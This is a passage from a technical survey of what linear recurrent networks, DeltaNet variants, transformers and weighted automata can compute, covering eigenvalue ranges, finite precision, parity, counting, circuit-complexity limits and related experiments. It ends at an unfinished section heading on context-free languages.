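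PD networks can't solve the matrix problem that DPLR networks can solve unless NC¹ equals PNC¹. Likewise, diagonal networks compute only functions in TC⁰, so they can't track permutations of five objects unless TC⁰ equals NC¹. The upper bounds and the four-layer constructions don't depend on any conjecture. The limits for the pattern ab and for the pairs don't either, but they apply only to single layers.

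Another conjecture separates linear networks from nonlinear ones. Merrill and colleagues use the problem of deciding whether a path leads from a start node to a target node in a graph where every node has at most one outgoing edge and the edges arrive in sorted order. An algorithm can solve this by remembering only the current node and replacing it with j whenever the current node is i and an edge (i, j) arrives. With start node 1 and edges (1, 3), (2, 5) and (3, 4), the current node changes from 1 to 3, stays at 3 when (2, 5) arrives, and then changes to 4.

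The comparison with i is nonlinear, and a one-layer nonlinear network can perform it with numbers of about log n bits. The graph problem is complete for L, the class of problems that a computer can solve with only logarithmic memory. The best known circuits for such problems have depth of order log² n. For n = 65,536, log² n is 256, compared with 16 for log n. If such problems have no circuits of depth about log n · log\* n, linear networks cannot solve the graph problem.

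### Experiments on graphs and matrix products

Merrill and colleagues trained five kinds of two-layer network on the graph problem and on products of 3 × 3 matrices. They used 70,000 training examples, each with 1 to 100 nodes or matrices, and trained for at most 60,000 steps. Each test set had 10,000 examples, with sizes of 1–100, 101–200 or 201–300.

The matrix task had two versions. In the modular version, after each matrix, the network had to give one entry of the product so far, modulo a fixed prime. In the integer version, it had to decide whether the upper left entry of the final product was 0.

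| Network | Graph problem | Modular product | Integer product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear recurrent | near-perfect at all sizes | near-perfect up to 100, moderate drop beyond | perfect or near-perfect at all lengths |
| RWKV-7, DeltaNet | high up to 100, large drop beyond | near-perfect up to 100, moderate drop beyond | perfect or near-perfect at all lengths |
| Mamba | high up to 100, large drop beyond | poor at all lengths | well below the best, better on longer products |
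| Transformer | high up to 100, large drop beyond | poor at all lengths | sharp drop beyond 100 |

The order of the networks agrees with the theory. But the matrix tasks do not test the step from NC¹ to PNC¹. There are only finitely many 3 × 3 matrices modulo a fixed prime, so a finite automaton can solve the modular version, which puts it in NC¹.

The integer version also has a finite-state shortcut, which is to track only the top row of the product modulo 11, using 11³ = 1,331 states. If the machine outputs "zero" whenever the entry is divisible by 11, it is always right when the entry is zero and usually right when it is not. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a network computes with unbounded integers. The graph results also need caution, because a network that fails on larger graphs after training might still be able to represent the solution with other weights.

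### A fixed number of bits

A recurrent network run in a fixed number format has finitely many states, at most 2^{dp} if its state consists of d numbers of p bits each. It can therefore recognise only regular languages, whatever its matrices are.

A state of 64 16-bit numbers can take at most 2^{1,024} values, which is more than enough for any realistic string. Rounding causes trouble much earlier. The 16-bit format bfloat16, common in training, has eight significant binary digits. A counter in this format stops at 256 because 257 rounds back to 256. The grouping of additions also affects the result. For example, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258, so a parallel scan and a step-by-step run can return different results. In the 64-bit format, the binary value also becomes too large to store once it has more than 1,024 digits.

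Parity shows how much the matrices matter when precision is fixed. A network could count the 1s and test whether the count is even, but after t symbols the count may need log₂(t + 1) bits. The one-unit layer whose state changes sign at every 1 needs only one bit, but the diagonal designs that Grazzi and colleagues examined do not allow its factor of −1.

They prove that a finite-precision linear network with any finite number of layers can compute parity at all lengths only if some matrix in some layer has an eigenvalue that is negative or not real. We can see why from the input 111… and a layer whose state is a single number. Each 1 applies the same update, h → ah + b. If a is not negative, the state moves in one direction and either approaches a limit or grows without end. With a = 1/2 and b = 1, for instance, it goes through 1, 1.5 and 1.75 towards 2. With rounding, the state eventually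 stops changing. The next layer then receives a constant input, so its state eventually stops changing too, but the parity changes with every 1.

### Negative eigenvalues and reflections

If k has length 1, DeltaNet's matrix I − βkkᵀ has the eigenvalue 1 − β once and the eigenvalue 1 otherwise. The original design keeps β between 0 and 1, so no eigenvalue is negative. Grazzi and colleagues let β go up to 2, which extends the range of eigenvalues from [0, 1] to [−1, 1]. At β = 2 the matrix is a reflection. With k = (1, −1)/√2, it is

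I − 2kkᵀ = [0, 1 ; 1, 0],

the swap in the two-state automaton for parity.

The same extension is possible in Mamba. Grazzi and colleagues trained diagonal networks to compute parity on strings of up to 40 bits and tested them on lengths from 40 to 256. The networks did no better than guessing with the range [0, 1] and scored perfectly with [−1, 1]. Language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters still trained stably after the change. They performed about as well as the originals on general text, and DeltaNet improved on code and mathematics.

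Counting modulo 3 is harder than parity because the state must return to its starting value after three steps instead of two. A real triangular matrix has only real eigenvalues, and so does any product of such matrices. On a repeated symbol, a layer with triangular matrices can at most double the period of its input, so stacked layers can produce the periods 2, 4 and 8 but not 3. Grazzi and colleagues prove that counting requires non-triangular matrices whenever the modulus is not a power of two.

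One DeltaNet layer has the same difficulty, since its matrices are symmetric and therefore have real eigenvalues. But two reflections whose axes are 60 degrees apart combine into a rotation by 120 degrees, and three of these rotations return the state to where it started. In a two-layer DeltaNet, the lower layer can track whether the count is odd or even while the upper layer alternates between the two reflections. Merrill and colleagues use the same idea to track positions in their four-layer DeltaNet.

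DeltaProduct, a later design, instead applies several factors of the form I − βkkᵀ for each input symbol. A permutation of m objects is a product of at most m − 1 swaps, so four factors are enough to track permutations of five objects in one layer. Sometimes fewer than m − 1 factors are enough. Permutations of four objects need only two, because the 24 permutations correspond to the 24 rotations of a cube, and every rotation in three dimensions is a product of two reflections. In its developers' experiments, one-layer DeltaProduct networks learned permutations of five objects, while a one-layer DeltaNet learned only parity. More factors also improved accuracy on strings longer than those in training, but each factor adds a step of computation per symbol.

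Grazzi and colleagues prove that networks whose matrices are products of such factors, with eigenvalues between −1 and 1, can recognise every regular language. No recurrent network with fixed precision can recognise any other language.

Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, tested whether networks learn to use the wider range from ordinary next-token prediction. They trained 280-million-parameter models on 15,000 recorded Python sessions of at most 64 commands. In these sessions, commands permute five variables and occasional print statements reveal some of the values. DeltaNet with the range [−1, 1] tracked the variables correctly in longer sessions in all five training runs. DeltaNet with [0, 1] and a transformer did not.

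Each layer of the successful model runs several recurrences, called heads, in parallel. One head in layer 12 consistently set β close to 2. When Siems and colleagues gradually restricted this head to nonnegative eigenvalues, accuracy fell sharply, while the same restriction on any other head had no effect. The model had therefore learned the reflection that the theory requires.

Probabilities cause a different problem. Suppose a program swaps two variables with probability 1/2 and then prints one of them, and the output shows the original order every time. The state vector holds the weights of the two orders. The possible swap has the matrix [1/2, 1/2 ; 1/2, 1/2], and the print statement sets the second entry to 0, so the state vector goes through

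(1, 0) → (1/2, 1/2) → (1/2, 0) → (1/4, 1/4) → (1/4, 0).

The weights halve in every round, and after 150 rounds they round to 0 in 32-bit floating point. The true probability of the original order is 1 after each print. Dividing by the sum of the entries would restore this value, but division isn't a linear update. Multiplying the print statement's matrix by 2 would prevent the decay here, but if the program printed the same variable several times in a row, the state would grow instead. Siems and colleagues construct sequences on which this representation shrinks exponentially, and conclude that linear networks can be worse than nonlinear ones when the input shows only part of what a program does.

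### A logarithmic number of bits

Theorists often compromise between exact arithmetic and a fixed format by letting the number of bits grow in proportion to log n for strings of length n. That many bits can store any count up to n, and the value of any fixed polynomial in such counts. A network can therefore compute |w|_a · |w|_b, compare the numbers of a's and b's, or run the sum-of-squares test for strings with equally many a's, b's and c's.

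A state of d numbers with c · log₂ n bits each has at most n^{cd} possible values. This bound is polynomial in n, so the model can't compute any function that must distinguish exponentially many prefixes, such as the binary value or the test for palindromes. Whether or not the updates are linear, the argument holds for any fixed number of layers, because we can count the states of all layers together.

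It also excludes the PNC¹-complete matrix problem. Matrices with entries −1, 0 and 1 can build the row (v, 0, 1) for any m-bit number v, using two matrices per bit. One copies v into the middle entry, and the other adds the middle entry and the new bit to v and clears the middle. A second sequence, also of length proportional to m, can then subtract any m-bit number k, so that the final entry is v − k. For any two different values of v, some k makes v − k positive for one and not for the other. The network must therefore distinguish 2ᵐ prefixes on inputs of length proportional to m, which is too many for a logarithmic number of bits. Merrill and colleagues therefore rely on numbers whose length can grow in proportion to the input when they place DeltaNet and RWKV-7 at the level of PNC¹.

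The upper bound is somewhat lower for linear networks with logarithmic precision. Their final output can take only polynomially many values, so a circuit can determine whether it is positive by comparing it with every possible positive value in parallel. This replaces the threshold test in the definition of PNC¹ with many zero tests and one layer of simple logic.

Retrieval needs more memory than counting. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) studies a task in which a network must track parity and also return one bit of its input, whose position is given only at the end. To be able to return any of N stored bits, a recurrent state must be able to take 2^N different values. A network built only from Gated DeltaNet layers, a variant of DeltaNet that can also shrink its whole state, therefore fails if the number of bits in its state grows more slowly than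 N.

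## What transformers can and cannot represent

A softmax attention layer stores the keys and values of all earlier symbols, so it does not have the memory limits of a fixed-size recurrent state. But it can combine the values only by averaging them. Some of these averages are functions that no weighted automaton computes, yet averaging alone cannot produce some functions that a weighted automaton computes with only two states.

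### Softmax attention as a quotient

Suppose that a layer has no information about positions, so the key k_σ and the value v_σ depend only on the symbol σ. Let τ be the last symbol of the string w, and q_τ its query. Every occurrence of σ then gets the same exponential, E_τ(σ) = exp(q_τᵀk_σ), and we can group the terms by symbol:

f(w) = N(w) / D(w), with N(w) = Σ_σ |w|_σ E_τ(σ) v_σ and D(w) = Σ_σ |w|_σ E_τ(σ).

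For a fixed last symbol τ, D and each entry of N are weighted counts of symbols, each of which a two-state automaton can compute. If the last symbol varies, an automaton can keep one count per symbol and use a read-out that depends on the last symbol. The conversion procedure for recurrent layers then gives an automaton with at most |Σ| + 2 states. The output of the layer is therefore a quotient of two rational series.

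If all keys are equal, v_a = 1 and v_b = 0, the layer returns |w|_a / |w|. No weighted automaton computes this function, by the rank proof for fractions. If the keys are still equal but a start marker has value 1 and every other symbol has value 0, the layer returns 1/(|w| + 1).

Almost every choice of values leads out of the rational series. Let the values be single numbers with v_a ≠ v_b, and let r = E_b(b)/E_b(a). For j ≥ 1, the string aⁱbʲ ends in b, so

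f(aⁱbʲ) = v_b + (v_a − v_b) · i/(i + rj).

The rank proof for i/(i + j) also works with rj in place of j, and adding a constant changes the rank by at most 1. A single softmax layer without positions therefore computes a rational series only if all symbols have the same value, in which case its output is constant.

The layer's output always lies between the smallest and the largest value, so the layer cannot return |w|_a. On a string of a's, it returns v_a whatever the length, so it cannot compute parity either.

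On strings of bounded length, an automaton can match the fraction of a's exactly. The number 1/n is the average of xⁿ⁻¹ over all x from 0 to 1, and a few well-chosen points reproduce this average when n is small. With x₁ ≈ 0.211 and x₂ ≈ 0.789, or exactly (1 ± 1/√3)/2, the formula

|w|_a · (x₁^{|w|−1} + x₂^{|w|−1}) / 2

gives the fraction of a's on every nonempty string of up to four symbols. On strings of five symbols it is too small by a factor of 35/36. Each point takes two states, so this automaton has four. In general, 2m states are enough for lengths up to 2m, and the Hankel blocks show that at least m are necessary.

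*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* also limits the length of the strings. It fills a Hankel table with the outputs of a one-layer transformer on short strings, approximates the table by one of rank r, and reads off an automaton with r states. The table has a row for every string up to the chosen length, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 symbols, strings of two symbols alone take up 2.5 billion rows. Nobody has yet tried the method on real transformers. The paper's recurrence also has a small error, because its last step divides by the denominator again when the update already keeps the weighted average.

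### Attention without the softmax

Linear attention replaces the exponential of qᵀk with the product φ(q)ᵀφ(k), where φ is a fixed function that turns a vector into a list of features. The query then comes out of the sum over positions, so the layer needs only two running totals:

S_t = S_{t−1} + φ(k_t)v_tᵀ and z_t = z_{t−1} + φ(k_t).

*MIRA* (2026) combines S_t and z_t into one linear recurrence whose transition matrix is the identity. If the layer divides φ(q_t)ᵀS_t by φ(q_t)ᵀz_t, its output is again a quotient. Without the division, the layer is a linear recurrent layer whose read-out depends on the last symbol, so a weighted automaton computes the same function.

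A stack of such layers still computes rational series if the steps between layers only add and multiply. Suppose that every entry of a layer's input at position j is a rational series of the prefix w₁…w_j. The layer multiplies entries of the key and value at each position j, sums these products over j, and multiplies the sum by an entry of the query at position n. Both multiplications preserve rationality because the pointwise product of rational series is rational. The sum also preserves it, because summing a rational series g over all prefixes of w gives the Cauchy product of g with the series that is 1 on every string.

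For example, two layers can count the pairs of an a and a later b in the same way as two stacked recurrent layers.

The outputs of these layers grow at most polynomially with the string length n. If the entries of a layer's input grow no faster than nᶜ, each product of three entries grows no faster than n³ᶜ, and the sum over n positions grows no faster than n³ᶜ⁺¹. Starting from c = 0, the exponents are 1, 4 and 13 after one, two and three layers. The binary value of a string can grow exponentially with n, so no fixed number of these layers can compute it.

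*Z-polyregular functions* (Colcombet, Douéneau-Tabot and Lopez, 2022) proves that the rational series over the integers with polynomial growth are exactly the functions that we can build from the 0-1 functions of regular languages with sums, integer multiples and Cauchy products. Building them doesn't require the star, which produces exponential functions such as (−2)^{|w|}.

Stacks of unnormalised attention layers with integer weights compute some, but not all, of the functions in the class of Colcombet and colleagues. On a string of n a's, the output at each position is a polynomial in the position, so the final output is a polynomial in n. Parity is in the class, but these stacks cannot compute it because it is not a polynomial in n. They also cannot return 1 if the string contains an a and 0 otherwise. On the string made of a b, n a's and another b, the output is a polynomial in n, and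 no polynomial is 0 at n = 0 and 1 at every n ≥ 1. In a full transformer, the nonlinear networks between the layers can make such tests.

*On the Expressivity of Selective State-Space Layers* (Cohen-Karlik, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) compares how many layers attention and Mamba need to compute polynomials when the inputs are real numbers instead of symbols. One attention layer without softmax computes a polynomial of degree 3, because the query, the key and the value are each linear in the input. A stack of N such layers therefore computes a polynomial of degree at most 3ᴺ, so reaching degree 1,000 takes at least seven layers. In contrast, one channel of a simplified Mamba layer can multiply all its inputs together as it reads them.

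*Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026) points out that unnormalised attention is hard to keep stable, because without the denominator its outputs no longer stay within the range of the values and can grow with the number of terms.

### Multiplying counts by averaging

Softmax layers can also multiply counts if there are small ReLU networks between them. The construction in *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) adds an end marker to the string and uses layers that attend equally to all positions, without position information or masking.

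With an end marker, the string abb has four positions. To multiply the number of a's by the number of b's, an attention layer first computes the fraction of positions that hold an a, which is 1/4, and stores it at every position. A ReLU network then keeps this number at each b and replaces it with 0 elsewhere. It computes max(0, u − (1 − s)), where u is the stored fraction and s is 1 at a b and 0 elsewhere. Since u is between 0 and 1, the result is u if s = 1 and 0 if s = 0. The positions now hold 0, 1/4, 1/4 and 0, and the next attention layer averages them to 1/8, which equals |w|_a · |w|_b / (|w| + 1)² = 2/16.

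Sälzer and colleagues prove that transformers can test any combination of polynomial inequalities between symbol counts, and so can recognise the strings with equally many a's, b's and c's. In their construction, k attention layers compute a product of k counts divided by (|w| + 1)ᵏ. Extra factors of the end marker's count, which is always 1, give lower-degree terms the same denominator as the rest. The sum of the terms then has the same sign as the polynomial.

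Every polynomial in the counts is also a rational series, so a weighted automaton with a threshold test recognises the same language when that language is defined by a single inequality. As with automata, the expressive power of transformers makes questions about them undecidable. Sälzer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide whether a transformer with two attention layers accepts at least one string, because the transformer's test can encode any polynomial equation in whole numbers.

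Attention can be restricted to average only over the positions with the highest score. Without position information, transformers with this attention can recognise only languages defined by combinations of polynomial inequalities, so they cannot recognise parity.

In experiments, softmax transformers learned to decide whether |w|_b ≤ |w|_aᵏ for k from 1 to 5. They were trained on 500,000 strings of up to 500 symbols. Accuracy was at least 99 percent on new strings of these lengths and between 94 and 97 percent on strings of 501 to 1,000 symbols. The results for large k are weaker evidence than they look. For k = 5, every test string with at least four a's satisfies the condition, because 4⁵ = 1,024 exceeds the maximum string length, so a network can get most answers right without computing fifth powers.

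### What a fixed number of layers rules out

If a transformer's symbol and position vectors stay within a fixed range, every later vector is bounded too, because attention averages vectors and the networks between attention layers are continuous. No fixed transformer of this kind can return |w|_a or the binary value at all lengths, because both are unbounded.

It cannot return parity as an exact 0 or 1 either, unless layer normalisation magnifies small differences. The attention scores stay within a fixed range, so on a string of length n no position receives more than C/n of the attention, for some constant C. Changing one earlier symbol therefore changes the final output by at most a constant divided by n, even after several layers, whereas parity changes by 1. Sälzer and colleagues credit Michael Hahn with a related impossibility proof from 2020.

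If only the sign of the output matters, a tiny difference is enough. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* reports a softmax construction for parity with a fixed number of layers, no layer normalisation, and position vectors that grow polynomially with the position. The work that introduced the construction also proves that one layer is not enough. Whether a transformer can recognise parity therefore depends on details such as the number of layers and how the output is read.

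Circuit complexity gives a broader limit. Merrill and colleagues explain that transformers with a fixed number of layers recognise only languages in TC⁰, the class for constant-depth circuits with majority gates. The result covers arithmetic in which each number can have polynomially many bits and a polynomially long Taylor series approximates the exponential. It also requires position vectors that such circuits can compute, since arbitrary vectors could contain the answer to an undecidable question.

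Some small automata solve problems that are probably outside TC⁰:

- An ordinary automaton with 120 states can keep track of the order of five objects. This problem is complete for NC¹, so no fixed-depth transformer can solve it unless TC⁰ = NC¹.
- A weighted automaton with three states can compute the upper left entry of a product of 3 × 3 matrices with entries −1, 0 and 1. Testing whether the entry is positive is complete for PNC¹, so no fixed-depth transformer can do it unless TC⁰ = PNC¹.

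TC⁰ ≠ PNC¹ is a weaker conjecture than TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, because PNC¹ contains NC¹, but nobody has proved either. Some differences in what the models can compute exactly don't depend on a conjecture. A transformer can compute the fraction of a's in a string, but no weighted automaton can. A weighted automaton can compute |w|_a, the number of a's, but no transformer with position vectors in a fixed range can. Both models can return 1 if the last symbol is an a and 0 otherwise, and both can recognise the strings with more a's than b's by testing for a positive output.

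The TC⁰ limit applies to a single pass through the network. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* reports a recent proof that softmax transformers can simulate any Turing machine if they can write intermediate symbols before answering.

Transformers can do much less with a fixed number of bits. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) proves that they can reproduce the next-symbol probabilities of every deterministic automaton that never returns to a state it has left. Each state has its own coordinate in the hidden vector, and the output layer looks up the probabilities for the coordinate that equals 1. Parity requires going back and forth between two states, so this construction does not cover it. Linear recurrent networks with suitable matrices can recognise every regular language, even with a fixed number of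 bits.

### Simulating an automaton with log T layers

The TC⁰ limit no longer applies if the number of layers may grow with the string's length. *Simulating Weighted Automata over Sequences and Trees with Transformers* (Rizvi, Lizaire and colleagues, 2024) shows that about log₂ T layers are enough to reproduce all the state vectors of a weighted automaton on strings of length T, using a different transformer for each length.

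At the start, each position t holds the matrix M_{w_t} of its symbol. In layer ℓ, it fetches the matrix stored 2^{ℓ−1} positions earlier and multiplies it by the one it holds. After one layer, it holds the product for the last two symbols, after two layers the last four, and after three layers the last eight. If the earlier position would fall before the start of the string, it fetches an identity matrix from padding there, which leaves its product unchanged.

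For the binary value, the matrix product along a block of k bits has the rows (2ᵏ, v) and (0, 1), where v is the block's value. The table shows v at every position for the string 10110010.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| After layer 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 11 | 6 | 12 | 9 | 2 |
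| After layer 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 11 | 22 | 44 | 89 | 178 |

In layer 3, for example, position 7 combines its own value, 9 (binary 1001), with the value from position 3, 5 (binary 101). It multiplies the 5 by 2⁴ because four bits follow 101, then adds the 9 to get 5 · 16 + 9 = 89. After the last layer, every position holds the product for its whole prefix, and applying that product to α gives the state vector.

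The construction represents position t by the point (cos(πt/T), sin(πt/T)) on a circle. Layer ℓ rotates the keys by a fixed angle, so the attention score is highest for the position 2^{ℓ−1} steps back. A second attention head attends to the current position.

Rizvi and colleagues give an exact version and an approximate one. For an automaton with d states, both need vectors with 2d² + 2 entries. Two entries hold the position, and the rest hold two copies of a d × d matrix.

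| Version | Attention | Multiplying the matrices | Hidden width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | hard: only the position with the highest score counts | a bilinear layer, which multiplies entries of two vectors | 2d² |
| Approximate | softmax | an ordinary feedforward network | 2d⁴ + 3d² + 1 |

With ten states, the vectors have 202 entries, and the approximate version has a hidden width of 20,301. These sizes do not depend on the permitted error, but the weights do. Softmax comes close to hard attention only if we multiply the scores by a large constant. For T = 64, the best score exceeds the next one by only about 0.0012, so the constant must be about 5,700 to give the neighbouring position a thousandth of the best position's weight. This constant grows roughly with T². The feedforward network must also multiply accurately over the whole range of entries, which for the binary value extends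 to about 2ᵀ.

Errors can also grow from layer to layer. In the bound of Rizvi and colleagues, each layer multiplies the earlier error by about twice the norm of the largest transition matrix, then adds its own error. Because there are only log₂ T layers, the total factor is polynomial in T, so the final error stays small if the multiplication is accurate enough.

The result extends work by Bingbin Liu and colleagues on ordinary deterministic automata, for which about log T layers are always enough. For some of these automata, including the one for parity, a constant number of layers is enough. Rizvi and colleagues prove only upper bounds, so they leave open whether some weighted automata need log T layers.

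### Trees

A weighted tree automaton assigns a vector to each leaf of a binary tree and computes the vector of every other node from those of its two children. The rule is bilinear, meaning linear in each child's vector separately. For example, an automaton can count the leaves labelled b by giving each leaf the vector (1, 1) if its label is b and (0, 1) otherwise, and combining (x, 1) and (y, 1) into (x + y, 1). Weighted context-free grammars use such automata to score the possible analyses of a sentence.

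The transformer of Rizvi and colleagues takes as input a tree written as a string with brackets. The first layers compute each node's depth by counting opening and closing brackets. Each opening bracket then attends to the starts of its left and right subtrees, and a feedforward network approximates the bilinear rule. Each later layer completes one more level of the tree, so the number of layers grows with the tree's depth. A balanced tree needs about log T layers.

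The most unbalanced tree, in which every left child is a leaf, needs about T layers. But such a tree is just a string, and the construction for strings would need only log T layers. Rizvi and colleagues ask whether a single construction could handle all trees in log T layers.

### What trained transformers learned

Rizvi and colleagues also trained transformers with two attention heads to output the state vectors of ten probabilistic automata from a public benchmark. The automata had 6 to 15 states, and all strings had 64 symbols. With 2 to 10 layers, the networks reached a mean squared error of about 0.001 or less for six of the ten automata. They needed between two and eight layers to do so, compared with the six suggested by the theory. For the other four automata, the lowest errors ranged from 0.0012 to 0.019. The networks end in a softmax, so the entries of their outputs add up to 1,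 whereas the entries of the automaton's unnormalised state vector add up to the probability of the prefix, which usually falls as the string gets longer.

A second task used the two-state automaton that counts the 0s in a binary string. The table gives the average error over ten runs.

| Layers | Length 16 | Length 32 | Length 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.203 | 0.445 | 1.107 |
| 4 | 0.0038 | 0.016 | 0.198 |
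| 6 | 0.0020 | 0.010 | 0.055 |
| 10 | 0.0012 | 0.0031 | 0.029 |

The error falls quickly at first and then levels off near log₂ T layers, as the theory predicts. Rizvi and colleagues report that rounding the outputs to whole numbers eliminated the error. But counting is a weak test of the doubling construction, because the fraction of 0s and the position already determine the count. The training strings were also all the same length as the test strings, so the experiment does not show whether the networks would work on longer ones.

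The error was small even when the vectors had far fewer entries than the construction uses. For an automaton with nine states that counts eight different symbols, the error fell from 1.67 with 2 entries to 0.026 with 16 and 0.0097 with 64. The construction would use 164, but it has to handle arbitrary matrices, and the matrices of a counting automaton only add 1 to an entry.

### Generating a string one symbol at a time

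After each prefix, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next symbol and to stopping. The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities assigned to each of its symbols in turn and to stopping at the end. Yang, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers*, call a model used in this way an autoregressor. They call a model a classifier if its output at the last position is the answer for the whole string.

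Transformers without position vectors have the same power as counter-free deterministic automata if each position attends only to the highest-scoring earlier position, with ties going to the latest. In a counter-free automaton, repeating any string eventually stops changing the state. The parity automaton is not counter-free, because every further 1 changes its state.

Such a classifier has finitely many possible outputs because it has finitely many states. The same transformer, used as an autoregressor, can assign infinitely many different probabilities to strings. For example, if at each step it either outputs an a or stops, each with probability 1/2, the string of n a's has probability 2^{−(n+1)}. A classifier can give every string of a's weight 1, but no autoregressor can, because its probabilities over all strings must add up to 1.

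With these autoregressors, each string follows a single path, as in a deterministic weighted automaton. Yang and colleagues prove that nondeterministic counter-free automata can compute more distributions. Suppose someone picks a fair coin or a loaded one at random and keeps using it, and the loaded one shows a with probability 0.8. A two-state weighted automaton can add the probabilities for the two coins. But the probability of another a, given that only a's have appeared so far, goes through

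0.65, 0.685, 0.716, …

and approaches 0.8 without ever reaching it. A model with finitely many states cannot produce infinitely many different next-symbol probabilities. The weighted automaton avoids this problem because it never computes them. Each one is the probability of a longer prefix divided by that of a shorter one, so it is a quotient of two rational series, like the output of an attention layer.

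Softmax attention can in turn generate distributions that no weighted automaton computes. Let a start marker have the value 1/2 and twice the attention weight of an ordinary symbol, and let a and b have the values 1 and 0. The layer then returns (|w|_a + 1)/(|w| + 2). Suppose the model stops with probability 1/2 after each prefix, and otherwise uses this number as the probability that the next symbol is an a. The string of n a's then has the probability

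2^{−(n+1)} · (1/2 · 2/3 · … · n/(n + 1))· 2⁰ = 2^{−(n+1)} / (n + 1).

If this distribution were rational, its pointwise product with 2^{|w|+1} would be rational too. But on a string of n a's the product is 1/(n + 1), which no weighted automaton computes.

Generating symbol by symbol can help even if we only ask which symbols may come next. For the strings ab, abab, ababab and so on, the last symbol determines the next one, so a very simple autoregressor suffices. A classifier must check the whole string at the end, which softmax transformers with fixed precision cannot do because, as classifiers, they treat ab and aab alike. If the repeated block is aab instead of ab, these transformers fail both as classifiers and as autoregressors.

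The effect also appears in transformers with arbitrary precision inside the attention and fixed precision elsewhere. With k layers, such a transformer used as a classifier can recognise strings made of k alternating blocks of a's and b's, but not k + 1. When it predicts which symbols may come next, it can handle k + 2 blocks, but not k + 3. Yang and colleagues use this difference to explain why transformers in earlier experiments on next-symbol prediction seemed to exceed the limits for classifiers.

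The hard-attention transformers are equally expressive as classifiers and as autoregressors if we consider only which strings are possible, but converting a classifier into an autoregressor can be computationally hard. After each prefix, the autoregressor must determine whether some continuation leads to acceptance. In the temporal logic that describes these transformers, no polynomial-time method can construct the formulas for this unless P = PSPACE.

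For real probabilities, Yang and colleagues note that there are still no good techniques for proving that autoregressors cannot compute a given distribution. They leave softmax attention with logarithmic precision, position vectors and intermediate reasoning steps to future work.

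## Adding a weighted-automaton state to a transformer

In *Rational Transductors*, Mohri runs a weighted automaton beside a transformer and adds the automaton's state vector to the input of every layer. A small automaton can keep track of the order of five objects, which a transformer with a fixed number of layers probably cannot do. The automaton cannot store a long string, but the transformer can use attention to look up any earlier symbol in it.

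### One recurrence for all layers

The automaton, or "rational head", usually has between 4 and 32 states and follows the familiar update h_t = M_{x_t} h_{t−1}, starting from h₀ = α. Let z_{l,t} be the transformer's vector at position t just before layer l. The layer then works on

z_{l,t} + W_l h_t

instead of z_{l,t}, where W_l is a trained matrix that belongs to this layer alone. If only the first layer received h_t, the later layers would have to preserve it in a vector that they also use for everything else. The head reads nothing but the input symbols, so one parallel scan computes h_t for all positions before the transformer starts.

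Ordinary position vectors are a special case. If every symbol has the same rotation matrix, with angle θ, the state after t symbols is (cos tθ, sin tθ), whatever the string. If only the symbol 1 rotates the state, the same head counts 1s instead of positions.

Mohri uses three main families of matrices. Diagonal-plus-low-rank matrices suit memories that fade, although the scan must still multiply dense matrices, because a product of such matrices generally loses the form. Orthogonal matrices keep the length of the state vector constant. Mohri obtains them with the Cayley transform,

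M = (I + A)(I − A)⁻¹, where Aᵀ = −A,

and can multiply the result by a factor below 1 to add forgetting. In a stochastic head, a softmax makes the entries of each column positive with sum 1. Several heads can run in parallel, and the layers then read all their states together.

### Parity and the missing half-turn

For parity, Mohri uses the two-state automaton whose matrix for a 1 swaps the entries of the state vector. The Cayley transform cannot produce this matrix. With two states, A has the rows (0, −a) and (a, 0), and

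M = 1/(1 + a²) · [1 − a², −2a ; 2a, 1 − a²].

This is a rotation by the angle θ with tan(θ/2) = a, whereas the swap is a reflection. Mohri fixes the mismatch by adding a third state, since swapping the first two entries and changing the sign of the third is a rotation in three dimensions.

However, that rotation is a half-turn, which the Cayley transform cannot produce in any dimension. The matrices it produces have eigenvalues of the form (1 + iμ)/(1 − iμ) with μ real, which never equals −1, but −1 is an eigenvalue of the matrix for 1 in the minimal parity automaton and therefore in every automaton that computes parity. With a third state, the head can only approach the swap as the entries of A grow. Similarly, with two states, it can only approach a change of sign at every 1. With a = 1,000, each step falls short of a half-turn by about 0.002 radians, so after 785 ones the state is off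 by a quarter-turn.

An exact solution exists if the transformer layers do part of the work. With a = 1, each 1 causes a quarter-turn, and the state goes through

(1, 0) → (0, 1) → (−1, 0) → (0, −1) → (1, 0).

The absolute value of the first entry is 1 after an even number of 1s and 0 after an odd number. A ReLU network can compute it as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), where x is the first entry. Multiplying a Cayley matrix by −1 would also work. Mohri mentions this option but prefers the third state.

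### Counting modulo k and regular languages

To count modulo k, Mohri uses k states and a matrix that moves each state to the next in a cycle. A Cayley head can exactly represent this matrix if k is odd, but not if k is even, because the matrix then again has −1 as an eigenvalue.

Mohri's proof for all regular languages uses Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes's theorem that a cascade built from two kinds of simple machine can simulate any finite automaton. In the first kind, every input permutes the states, as in a counter. In the second, every input either leaves the state alone or resets it to a fixed value. Orthogonal heads can implement the permutations, and stochastic heads can implement the resets. Each machine's matrices depend on the states of the machines before it, so the cascade needs a stacked version of the architecture, in which later heads read the output of earlier transformer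 layers.

The single-head design can also recognise every regular language. As Mohri notes in the proof, a stochastic head with one state per automaton state can use the automaton's 0-1 matrices. Softmax outputs only approach 0 and 1, so such a head sends a little weight to the wrong states at every step, but if that is one part in a million, the error matters only after about a million steps.

These small heads depend on trained matrices. Mohri also proves that a head with random matrices can reproduce any automaton's state vectors through a linear map if it has at least as many states as there are strings. For binary strings of up to 10 bits, that means 2,047 states, compared with two for a trained parity head.

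### Are context-free languages out of reach?

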